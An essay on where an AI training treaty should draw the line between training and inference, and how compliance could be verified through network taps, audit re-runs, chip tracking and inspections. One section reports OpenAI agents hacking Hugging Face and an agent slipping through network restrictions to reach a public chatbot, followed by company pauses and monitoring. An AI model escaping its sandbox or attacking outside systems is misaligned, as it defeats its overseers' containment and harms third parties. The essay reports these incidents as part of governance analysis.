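Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and needs fewer computing resources than retraining them all. A model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. For a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix, LoRA might train two smaller matrices, 10,000 by 16 and 16 by 10,000, whose product adjusts the output of the original. The developer then trains 320,000 numbers instead of 100 million.

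A literal definition of training could miss LoRA, because it trains added weights and never changes the original ones. The rule would have to treat the added weights as part of the model. LoRA also reduces network traffic much more than it reduces computation, since the gradient calculation still has to pass through the whole model. If a developer of a 671-billion-weight model trained only 0.32% as many weights, exchanging gradients at one megabyte per second would take 72 minutes instead of 15 days. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether anyone could use such methods for pre-training.

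Counting computation has a different weakness here, because a modest amount of further training can improve a model considerably. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters and its partners improved Qwen3.5-397B, a Chinese model with public weights. They updated all the weights using no more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips, and report that the final three-week run cost under $450,000. If each chip ran at 40% of a peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the run took roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or half a percent of a 10²⁶ threshold.

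On the developers' own tests, the average score rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, close to the 79.5% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. But the tests emphasise legal work, and the model's coding score fell from 43.9% to 39.9%, compared with 57.4% for Opus. The run also depended on the computation already used to train the Qwen model. A small run can therefore bring an existing model near the frontier in some fields, but this is much weaker evidence that small runs can replace frontier training.

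Because a model's running total includes its original training, a strict rule would require every later change to a model above 10²⁶ FLOP to be made at a declared site. A hospital adapting such a model to its own records would have to do the work there. Negotiators could allow a small amount of further training elsewhere, perhaps the 10²³ FLOP that MIRI would permit for post-training. Ordinary fine-tuning would mostly fit within that allowance, but so might some dangerous modifications, such as removing a model's refusal to help with weapons.

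### Training data written by models

A developer can use one model to generate textbooks, solutions or conversations and then train another model on them. Generating this synthetic data is inference, even if it takes more computation than the training that follows. A model with a trillion weights would need about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to generate 10 trillion tokens. Training a model with 100 billion weights on those tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third as much.

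The second model can also learn abilities from the first, which is called distillation. If only the second model's own training is counted, its compute total makes it look less capable than it is. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) mentions Anthropic's claim that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. The chips serving Claude produced those answers, and this work would have looked like any other use.

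When a model writes an answer, nobody can tell whether someone will later train on it. Confining the generation of synthetic data to declared sites would therefore also confine much ordinary inference, which would defeat the purpose of the rule. Negotiators could instead require developers at declared sites to report where their training data came from, and to count the computation used to generate any of it deliberately as part of training. That would catch a developer that trains on its own model's output, but it would do little about one that secretly collects answers from a competitor's model.

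### Experiments and evaluations

Developers use most of their research computing for work other than final training runs, which produce the models they release. Before a large run, they test ideas on smaller models, generate data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate what share of three companies' spending on research and development computing went to final runs.

| Company | Period | Spending on R&D computing | Share for final runs |
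|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These shares are uncertain, and they measure spending rather than operations. Chips often sit idle during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. OpenAI has also grown quickly since 2024, and its spending may now follow a different pattern. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026.

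A compute threshold applied to each model would leave nearly all experiments unrestricted. A laboratory could run a thousand experiments at 10²³ FLOP each, using 10²⁶ FLOP in total, without any model coming near the limit. It could then take the best method to a declared site for one final run. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns which ideas work could reproduce a model for a fraction of its full development cost. Similarly, experiments at undeclared sites could make a secret final run shorter and more likely to succeed.

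Counting a company's experiments together would close this gap, but it would confine almost all AI research by large companies to declared sites. The agreement would then be much less appealing as a way to let research continue. Exempting small experiments seems better, much as the ABM Treaty left laboratory research unrestricted.

Evaluations are harder to classify. An evaluator gives the model a task and scores the result, as in the first part of an RL step. If the developer later trains on the scored attempts, the evaluation has become part of an RL run. The rule could allow evaluations anywhere as long as nobody trains on the results, but an inspector could check this only by tracing where the declared site's training data came from.

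Location matters more for evaluations of a new model. If a developer had to keep the model at a declared site until it passed agreed tests, those tests would have to take place there. Outside evaluators would need access to the site, and the developer would control the computers they worked on. Sending the weights to an evaluator's own data centre would make the tests more independent, but someone could then steal the weights from there too.

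### Models that keep learning in use

A model that adjusts its weights after conversations with users would be doing training and inference on the same chips, possibly within seconds of each other. Each adjustment might use little compute, but a popular service would make many of them. For a model with 100 billion weights, learning from a 1,000-token answer takes about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. At a billion answers a day, the total would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 167 days.

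Under a running total, the company would then have to make further adjustments at a declared site and send the new weights back to its inference centres. The model would no longer learn from users immediately, and the company would have to send users' private conversations to a site open to foreign inspectors.

Some companies might prefer to give each user a separate copy of a model. Each copy would learn from only one person's conversations, so its training total would barely rise. But a developer could try to combine the copies later. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest merging models trained separately on different kinds of reasoning, though they leave open whether this works. A merged model's total would have to include the training of all its copies. Otherwise, developers could use the exception for personal models to split up a large training run.

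A model can also appear to learn without any change to its weights if its operator saves notes from earlier conversations and adds them to later prompts. This would count as inference under the definition, however much the notes improved the model's work. Restricting it would be impractical, since the notes could be ordinary text files.

### Getting more from a model without training it

Spending more computation on each answer can improve a model's results. The simplest method is to produce many answers and keep the best. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

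1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87%.

The developer also needs a reliable way to recognise the right answer, such as a program that checks a proof. If the model has no chance of solving the problem, extra attempts do not help.

Epoch AI finds that for tasks a model can already solve with enough computation, adding inference often seems more efficient than doing more RL. But more RL can also enable a model to do tasks that it could not do with any amount of inference. Training therefore still determines some of what a model can do, so a rule confining training would still control something important.

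In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that ability increasingly comes from repeated sampling, longer reasoning and the tools and memory around a model, while laws with computation thresholds count only training. He suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might, through repeated sampling or deeper reasoning, match what a model answering in a single pass would need 10²⁶ FLOP of training to do. He gives no measurement for this hundredfold saving, and it would surely vary by task. Even a smaller saving would let a state get more from models trained below the threshold, though each answer would take more computation.

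### AI agents that do AI research

The strongest reason to worry about leaving inference unrestricted is that models can help to build their successors. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that put the share of its AI research and development led by Claude at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure needs outside confirmation. Leading work is also different from choosing the research programme or producing a better model.

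Agents at an undeclared inference centre could write training code, analyse experiments and look for more efficient methods without changing their own weights. A developer would still have to train the next model, and probably run many experiments first, but the agents' work could reduce the computation needed for that training. If agents made the computation needed for a given ability fall twice as fast, a 10²⁶ threshold would weaken as much in one year as it otherwise would in two.

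The agents might not need much computing power. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, predicts that the leading company in 2027 will use 5–10% of its computing power to run AI systems for its own research, and 35% for experiments. If that is about right, inspectors could not count on detecting automated research from an inference centre's total computing use. Restricting it would mean checking what the models were doing, which is far more intrusive than checking whether a site trains them.

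### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI stopped some inference as well as training in 2026, because its models were dangerous while running. Its August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cites the July hack of the model-sharing company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, and early evidence that a forthcoming model might have critical cyber abilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company had paused inference in its research clusters for work in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused RL for two weeks on models intended for release.

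In a second incident, on 20 September, an agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web but found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after further security work, and NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that internal inference resumed the same day.

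OpenAI paused capable models that were using tools, whether or not their weights were changing. A confinement rule would have allowed the paused inference at any data centre in the world. The rule could still be useful, because it is mainly about who trains new models, while OpenAI was trying to contain its existing ones. But governments worried about escaping agents would need security rules for inference too.

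Such rules would require extra computation. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI now monitors tool use by its Astra models during inference as well as training, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation it covers. OpenAI can do this because it controls the models and can read what they write. A foreign inspector would need similar access to private conversations or have to trust the company's reports.

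### Does the boundary still catch the important runs?

The amount of computation used to train a model is already an imperfect guide to its ability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computation for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model, though it probably used more for GPT-5's whole development. A threshold set between the two runs would have confined GPT-4.5's final run to declared sites but let OpenAI train GPT-5 anywhere. If developers continue to improve models through experiments, synthetic data and longer reasoning, a rule based on final runs will cover less of their progress.

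Even so, Ansari concludes that thresholds remain useful for identifying models that may be highly capable, provided governments do not rely on them alone. Pre-training a frontier model from scratch still takes a great many chips for weeks, and current network and power measurements detect that kind of work best. A confinement rule that counted RL attempts would cover much of the rest of a large run. It would be weakest on improvements to existing models and research done by agents.

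Regulating inference instead would not solve the verification problem. Ansari reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that companies already sell or use the underlying technology for fifteen of them. He rated none as adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself, which is the kind of state a treaty would have to check. The boundary between training and inference is therefore worth keeping for now, but negotiators should expect to revise it often.

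The United States and the Soviet Union had the same difficulty defining a missile-defence "test". The American interpretation of 1972 was followed by a joint definition in 1978, a rule on the timing of radar use in 1985 and speed limits for targets in the 1997 agreements. AI methods change faster, so a commission that took six years to agree on a definition would be far too slow. In May 2025, Jaghouar and colleagues reported what they called the first globally distributed RL run of a model with 32 billion weights. By April 2026, *TensorHub* was describing RL across two data centres as a production scenario.

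The 1985 rule is a more useful precedent because observers could check when radars were used without judging their purpose. An AI agreement could similarly limit how often an undeclared site may load new weights, perhaps to once a week. Ordinary services could work within that limit, but RL attempts depend on recent weights. INTELLECT-2's servers kept only the last five versions of the weights, and the system usually rejected attempts made with older ones. At 22 minutes a step, a site with weekly updates would fall about 460 steps behind between updates.

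Inspectors would still have to recognise compressed updates hidden in other traffic, and companies could not improve a service more than once a week without an exception. The limit would also not restrict synthetic data, which a model can generate for months without new weights.

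## How could anyone know that no frontier training happens elsewhere?

At present, nobody could be confident that no frontier training happens elsewhere. A verifier (the state or international body that checks compliance) would have to check that known inference centres are not used for frontier training, and also find data centres that nobody has reported. Recording equipment could probably handle the first task after several years of development. The second relies on tracking where chips go, satellite images, inspections and people who report violations, and would leave more doubt.

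For both tasks, states would have to list their large inference centres as well as their declared sites for frontier training, and let the verifier install equipment at the inference centres.

### Why missile tests were easier to watch

Missile-defence tests took place outdoors, where satellites and radars could follow them, and distant receivers could pick up signals from the radars that guided the interceptors. The equipment also stood in only a few places, so the Soviet delegation could claim in 1972 that "national means", each country's own monitoring systems, were enough to identify the ranges.

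AI training takes place inside a building, and its data travels through cables. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that a state cannot reliably find out from outside what a rival's data centres are computing. Spies and hackers may learn a great deal, but probably not the details of every computation all the time. Outside observation is more useful for judging how much computing and power infrastructure a rival has, which makes it harder for the rival to leave sites off its list of declared sites.

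Daley compares AI with missile silos and fermenters. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, and a frontier data centre is as hard to hide as a group of them. But its use is as hard to determine from outside as that of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons and may stand in a factory full of unrelated commercial secrets. A verifier would therefore need access to the inside of the data centre.

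### Recording the work and running it again

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a way to monitor servers that are already in use. The paper is a MIRI working draft, published to attract criticism. Inspectors would first divide an inference centre into groups of a few hundred chips and make sure that each group could communicate with the outside only through monitored cables. The checks would then proceed in six steps:

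1. A splitter, which can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, copies the light in each cable to a device called a network tap. The tap computes a hash of each batch of data. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the data, but does not reveal what the data says.
2. The tap sends the hashes to both the verifier and the operator of the data centre. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.
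3. The operator keeps the traffic, or a means of reproducing it exactly, and writes a log of what each part was, such as the answer to a particular request.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to load the matching data into a small, isolated auditing cluster inside the data centre.
5. The cluster checks the data against the hashes and repeats the computation with the model and settings that the operator declared. It should get the same output.
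6. The cluster determines whether the work was training or inference and whether the rules allowed it, and reports only the result.

If the operator cannot produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the repeated computation gives a different output, the operator may have made a false declaration or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so the parties have to investigate.

As with an interconnect limit, the small groups would help verify a confinement rule. If each chip were as fast as an H100 and ran at 40% utilisation, 300 chips would take about 26 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A faster run would have to combine many groups, and the gradients they exchanged would pass through the taps. The operator could not explain that traffic as inference, because rerunning the declared inference would not reproduce it.

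The taps would also record files entering each group, so a verifier looking for hidden reinforcement learning could check how often an inference centre loaded new weights.

### Why the share of training is not enough

The proposed system records enough to identify every forward pass because coarser figures contain little information about which models a site trained or ran, or for what purpose. It would be simpler for each site to report only the share of its computation that goes to training, but Cankaya expects this to be too coarse to stop secret AI development, and says the same of a model's total training FLOP.

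Cankaya considers broader rules than confinement, including approval of each model before use and a list of forbidden uses, but the objection also applies to confinement. A centre with the equivalent of 446,000 H100s performs about 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year at 40% utilisation. If 5% of this goes to training, that is 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for either 280 permitted runs of 10²⁴ FLOP or two forbidden runs of 10²⁶, so the reported share would not show which took place.

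### How many samples a verifier would need

A frontier run is so large that a verifier could find it by checking a small number of records. If the operator has falsely described a share p of its computation, the chance that n random samples include some of it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A centre with 100,000 H100s performs about 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. A secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP, spread over the year, would use about 8% of that. If the verifier took 37 random samples, the chance that at least one would catch the run is 1 − 0.92³⁷, or about 95%. To have the same chance of catching it by its halfway point, the verifier would have to take all 37 samples within the first six months. In a country with ten million such chips, the run would use only about 0.08% of the computation, and the verifier would need about 3,800 samples for a 95% chance of catching it.

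These numbers hold only if re-running a false record always exposes it and the records cover all the computation. An operator might, for example, falsely report that some chips were idle. Cankaya suggests checking this by filling a machine's memory with random data and then asking for randomly chosen pieces of it. A machine can read its own working memory in about a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching data from another machine takes one or two microseconds, so a quick answer would suggest that the random data fills the memory and leaves no room for a model. The test would interrupt normal work for tens of minutes, or for hours if it included the storage drives.

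Cankaya does not expect any system to make cheating impossible. A state that wants to cheat while remaining in the agreement has to escape detection every time, so it should be deterred if

probability of detection × cost of exposure > gain from cheating.

This deterrent weakens if the state can pass off a failed check as a technical fault. Real faults will also occur, for example when a cosmic ray changes a bit in memory, and an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation. The parties would have to measure the normal error rate in advance and agree on how to investigate failed checks.

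### What engineers have built so far

When Cankaya wrote the draft, nobody had built the whole system, though several parts existed. Network taps are ordinary commercial products. Deutsche Börse, for instance, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt exchange. Researchers at Rice University have built a switch that removes hidden messages from the timing and headers of network traffic. The switch is programmable, but a treaty would probably need one with its functions fixed in hardware, because that is harder to tamper with.

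Re-running the work exactly is also difficult, because chips round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. A research system called Verde avoids this by controlling the order of operations, and has produced identical language-model outputs on several kinds of Nvidia chip. Amodo Design, the company that built the traffic limiter described earlier, has compared types of tap and begun testing the memory check.

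Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Whether that is realistic depends partly on how much traffic crosses the monitored cables, which the draft lists as an open question. Monitoring the declared training sites in the same way would be harder, because training moves far more data between chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that manufacturers would have to redesign the surrounding hardware before taps could capture everything passing between individual chips.

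### The secrets at risk

The recorded traffic would include users' conversations. The auditing cluster would also need the model's weights and, for permitted training runs, the training data and code. Cankaya's main safeguard is that none of this leaves the data centre, even in encrypted form, and the verifier receives only hashes and results.

But the taps belong to the verifier, who might design them to smuggle information out, so their signals would pass through a converter that the operator controls. The converter turns the light into an electrical signal and back, then sends it on at random intervals, which erases any message hidden in the timing or the light itself. The verifier gets a copy of what the converter sends and can check that the operator has not altered the hashes.

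The auditing cluster needs stricter protection, because leaking even a few bits from it could matter. It would contain at least three computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. All of them would run the same checks, and no result would leave the cluster unless their results matched. The verifier could still leak one bit by deliberately making its computer produce a different result, so the parties would limit how many faults they tolerated.

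This arrangement avoids the need for a complex chip that both sides trust, which may be impossible to make. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is very hard to find even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In the auditing cluster, each party would therefore compare outputs on a simple computer of its own. Ordinary AI chips would repeat the computation without receiving the output the operator had claimed, so they could not copy it.

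Harack and colleagues propose doing the checking in a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. That would be easier to protect than a cluster in every inference centre, but companies would have to let encrypted weights and data leave their premises. Instead of taps, this plan could use confidential computing, a security feature on some leading AI chips that can process data without revealing it to either party. Current versions have the weaknesses described earlier. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security hardware.

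Even pass-or-fail results can reveal something when there are many of them. Daley warns that a series of compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that patterns of chip outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. The verifier could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. He wants the inspected party to be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on, but calls it a conjecture that this could work against a hostile state.

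### Tracking the chips

This equipment is useless at a data centre the verifier does not know about. Baker and colleagues note that a verification system is only about as good as its weakest part, because a state would try to cheat there. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover both known and unreported data centres.

| Layer | What it would do | Readiness |
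|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips sign records of their own work or refuse forbidden work. | Present versions are probably hackable, and better ones could require new chips. |
| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips or servers. | Some versions could go onto existing hardware, but the strongest need a redesign. |
| Physical sensors | The verifier compares power use and other signals with the declared work. | Sensors could go onto existing hardware, but the analysis has unsolved problems. |
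| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence. | Could start soon, with uncertain results. |
| Interviews | The verifier questions employees about a limited set of topics. | Could start soon, with uncertain results. |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and interception. | Already exists, but other countries find it hard to check. |

Taps and sensors alone cannot find a hidden site, so Baker and colleagues would combine them with chip accounting. The verifier would track a random sample of AI chips from the factory to their destruction, checking where they were and who owned them. Inspections, video cameras and hard-to-forge identification numbers would help confirm the records.

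The same arithmetic applies to chips as to computing records. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 8,000 H100s for a year. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If 8,000 out of 2 million were missing, a random check of 750 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. The same run would need fewer chips if they were faster, so the verifier would have to check a larger sample.

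This works only for chips on the list. Companies had already bought millions of AI chips before anyone proposed to track them, so the verifier would have to reconstruct where those went. Baker and colleagues think this may be possible for many of them. If the verifier missed a few thousand chips, those could be enough for a frontier run. The problem should shrink as old chips wear out or become too slow to be useful.

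Chips that stop working without regular permission from the verifier would make a hidden site useless even if nobody found it. But they would also let the verifier switch off a rival's data centres, which few governments would accept. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive, since four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

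### Power, satellites and inspections

Large data centres use enough electricity to stand out. Fairwater Wisconsin's computing equipment is equivalent to 446,000 H100s and draws 369 megawatts. At the same ratio, 100,000 H100s would need about 83 megawatts and 8,000 about 7 megawatts. A verifier would want an explanation for any new 83-megawatt load, but many ordinary factories use 7 megawatts. Electricity records would therefore be much better at revealing sites that could finish a training run within a month than sites that would need a year.

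Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to the six layers, because images can suggest where to look but cannot show what is inside a building. News reports or social media posts may also mention construction. Suppliers of specialised data centre equipment could disclose their sales, and auditors could check whether a company's spending matched its reported activities.

A visit could then settle many of the doubtful cases. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, examines the design of nuclear facilities and inspects them during construction to make sure they have no hidden rooms or pipes. Inspectors could do the same at data centres. Representatives of the host country would accompany them throughout, as in nuclear inspections, to protect unrelated secrets.

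### People who might talk

Frontier training still involves many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and 1,254 in Google's paper on Gemini, not including most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Under a whistleblower programme, employees could privately read some of what their employer had told the verifier and say whether it was true. They would meet the verifier regularly in person, so their employer could not easily stop them from speaking. The programme could also accept anonymous reports and pay rewards.

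Suppose each person who knew about a secret run had an independent 1% chance of reporting it. If 287 people knew, the chance of at least one report would be 94%, but with 50 people it would be 39%. Real chances would not be independent, since a state could choose loyal staff and watch them closely. The number of people who know may also fall as AI systems do more of the research, though someone would still have to build the data centre and obtain the chips.

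Interviews could expose a violation even if nobody meant to report it, because a group of people may struggle to tell a consistent false story. Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's cooperation. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than from its own inspectors. A country without strong intelligence services would have to rely on other countries' services, though in a US-Chinese agreement each side would have good reason to watch the other.

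### How soon this could work

Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data centre computation could not be verified if states adopted them today, but could be after five years of serious effort. Equipment separate from the AI chips might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install. New features inside the chips would take years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing. The estimate allows for some difficult conditions, including training spread efficiently over many small sites and rapid improvement in training methods.

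The five-year estimate is still a judgement based on research and discussions among specialists, and nobody has tested a complete system against a determined state. Baker and colleagues are similarly hopeful about the long term, but they expect that the technical layers could still be evaded until researchers make substantial progress. The five years also start only once serious work begins. In early 2025, Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems were receiving little or no work. They mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, roughly the price of 130 H100 chips.

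### Three inspections or seven

Even with better equipment, governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Daley recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording.

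Suppose there were 80 suspicious tremors a year, ten of them secret tests, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. Three inspections would have had a 33% chance of catching at least one test, and seven a 62% chance. Seismic evidence would have improved both figures by helping inspectors choose. But scientists could not determine scientifically whether a one-in-three risk of exposure would deter the Soviet Union, or whether the extra assurance from seven inspections was worth four more visits by possible spies.

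Exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity weakens the seismic signal, but nobody knew how well this would work in practice, and each side of the American debate used that uncertainty to support its case. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, says opponents of a ban assumed the conditions most favourable to cheating and treated any remaining possibility of it as unacceptable. Supporters stressed how difficult such a test would be and what a state would lose if caught. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

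### What the dispute means for AI

Daley expects the same argument over limits on AI training. A supporter of limits could conclude from 1963 that insisting on near-certainty can deprive both sides of a useful agreement. On that view, a verifier needs only a good chance of finding a large secret run before the run can do serious damage. US Secretary of State George Shultz took a similar position in 1988 on the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Harack and colleagues quote him as saying, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification," but he still judged that treaty's inspections good enough.

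An opponent could answer that a secret AI run might do more harm than a secret bomb test. One more test would not have changed the nuclear balance much, but a single model might give its owner a lasting advantage. A 5% chance of missing a secret run could then be too high, and the opponent would demand more access. How serious this worry is depends on whether one run could be decisive. If not, a state would have to cheat repeatedly, risking exposure each time.

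Daley also warns that better monitoring can make agreement harder. If a state fears that inspectors will learn too much, it restricts their access, which leaves more doubt, so the other side demands still more access. He proposes that scientists from both sides test monitoring systems together before governments commit to positions. An international group of experts did this for nuclear test monitoring over two decades, and its methods later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin as national or unofficial exercises.

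The parties may find it fairly easy to agree on the number of checks at known inference centres. Each extra inspection in 1963 would have brought more foreigners onto Soviet territory, whereas an extra sample in a sealed auditing cluster would normally show the verifier only that one more sample had passed. Agreeing on visits to suspected hidden sites would be harder. Some of these sites would be military bases or secret laboratories with nothing to do with AI, and their owners would have the same reasons as Khrushchev to keep the number of visits low.
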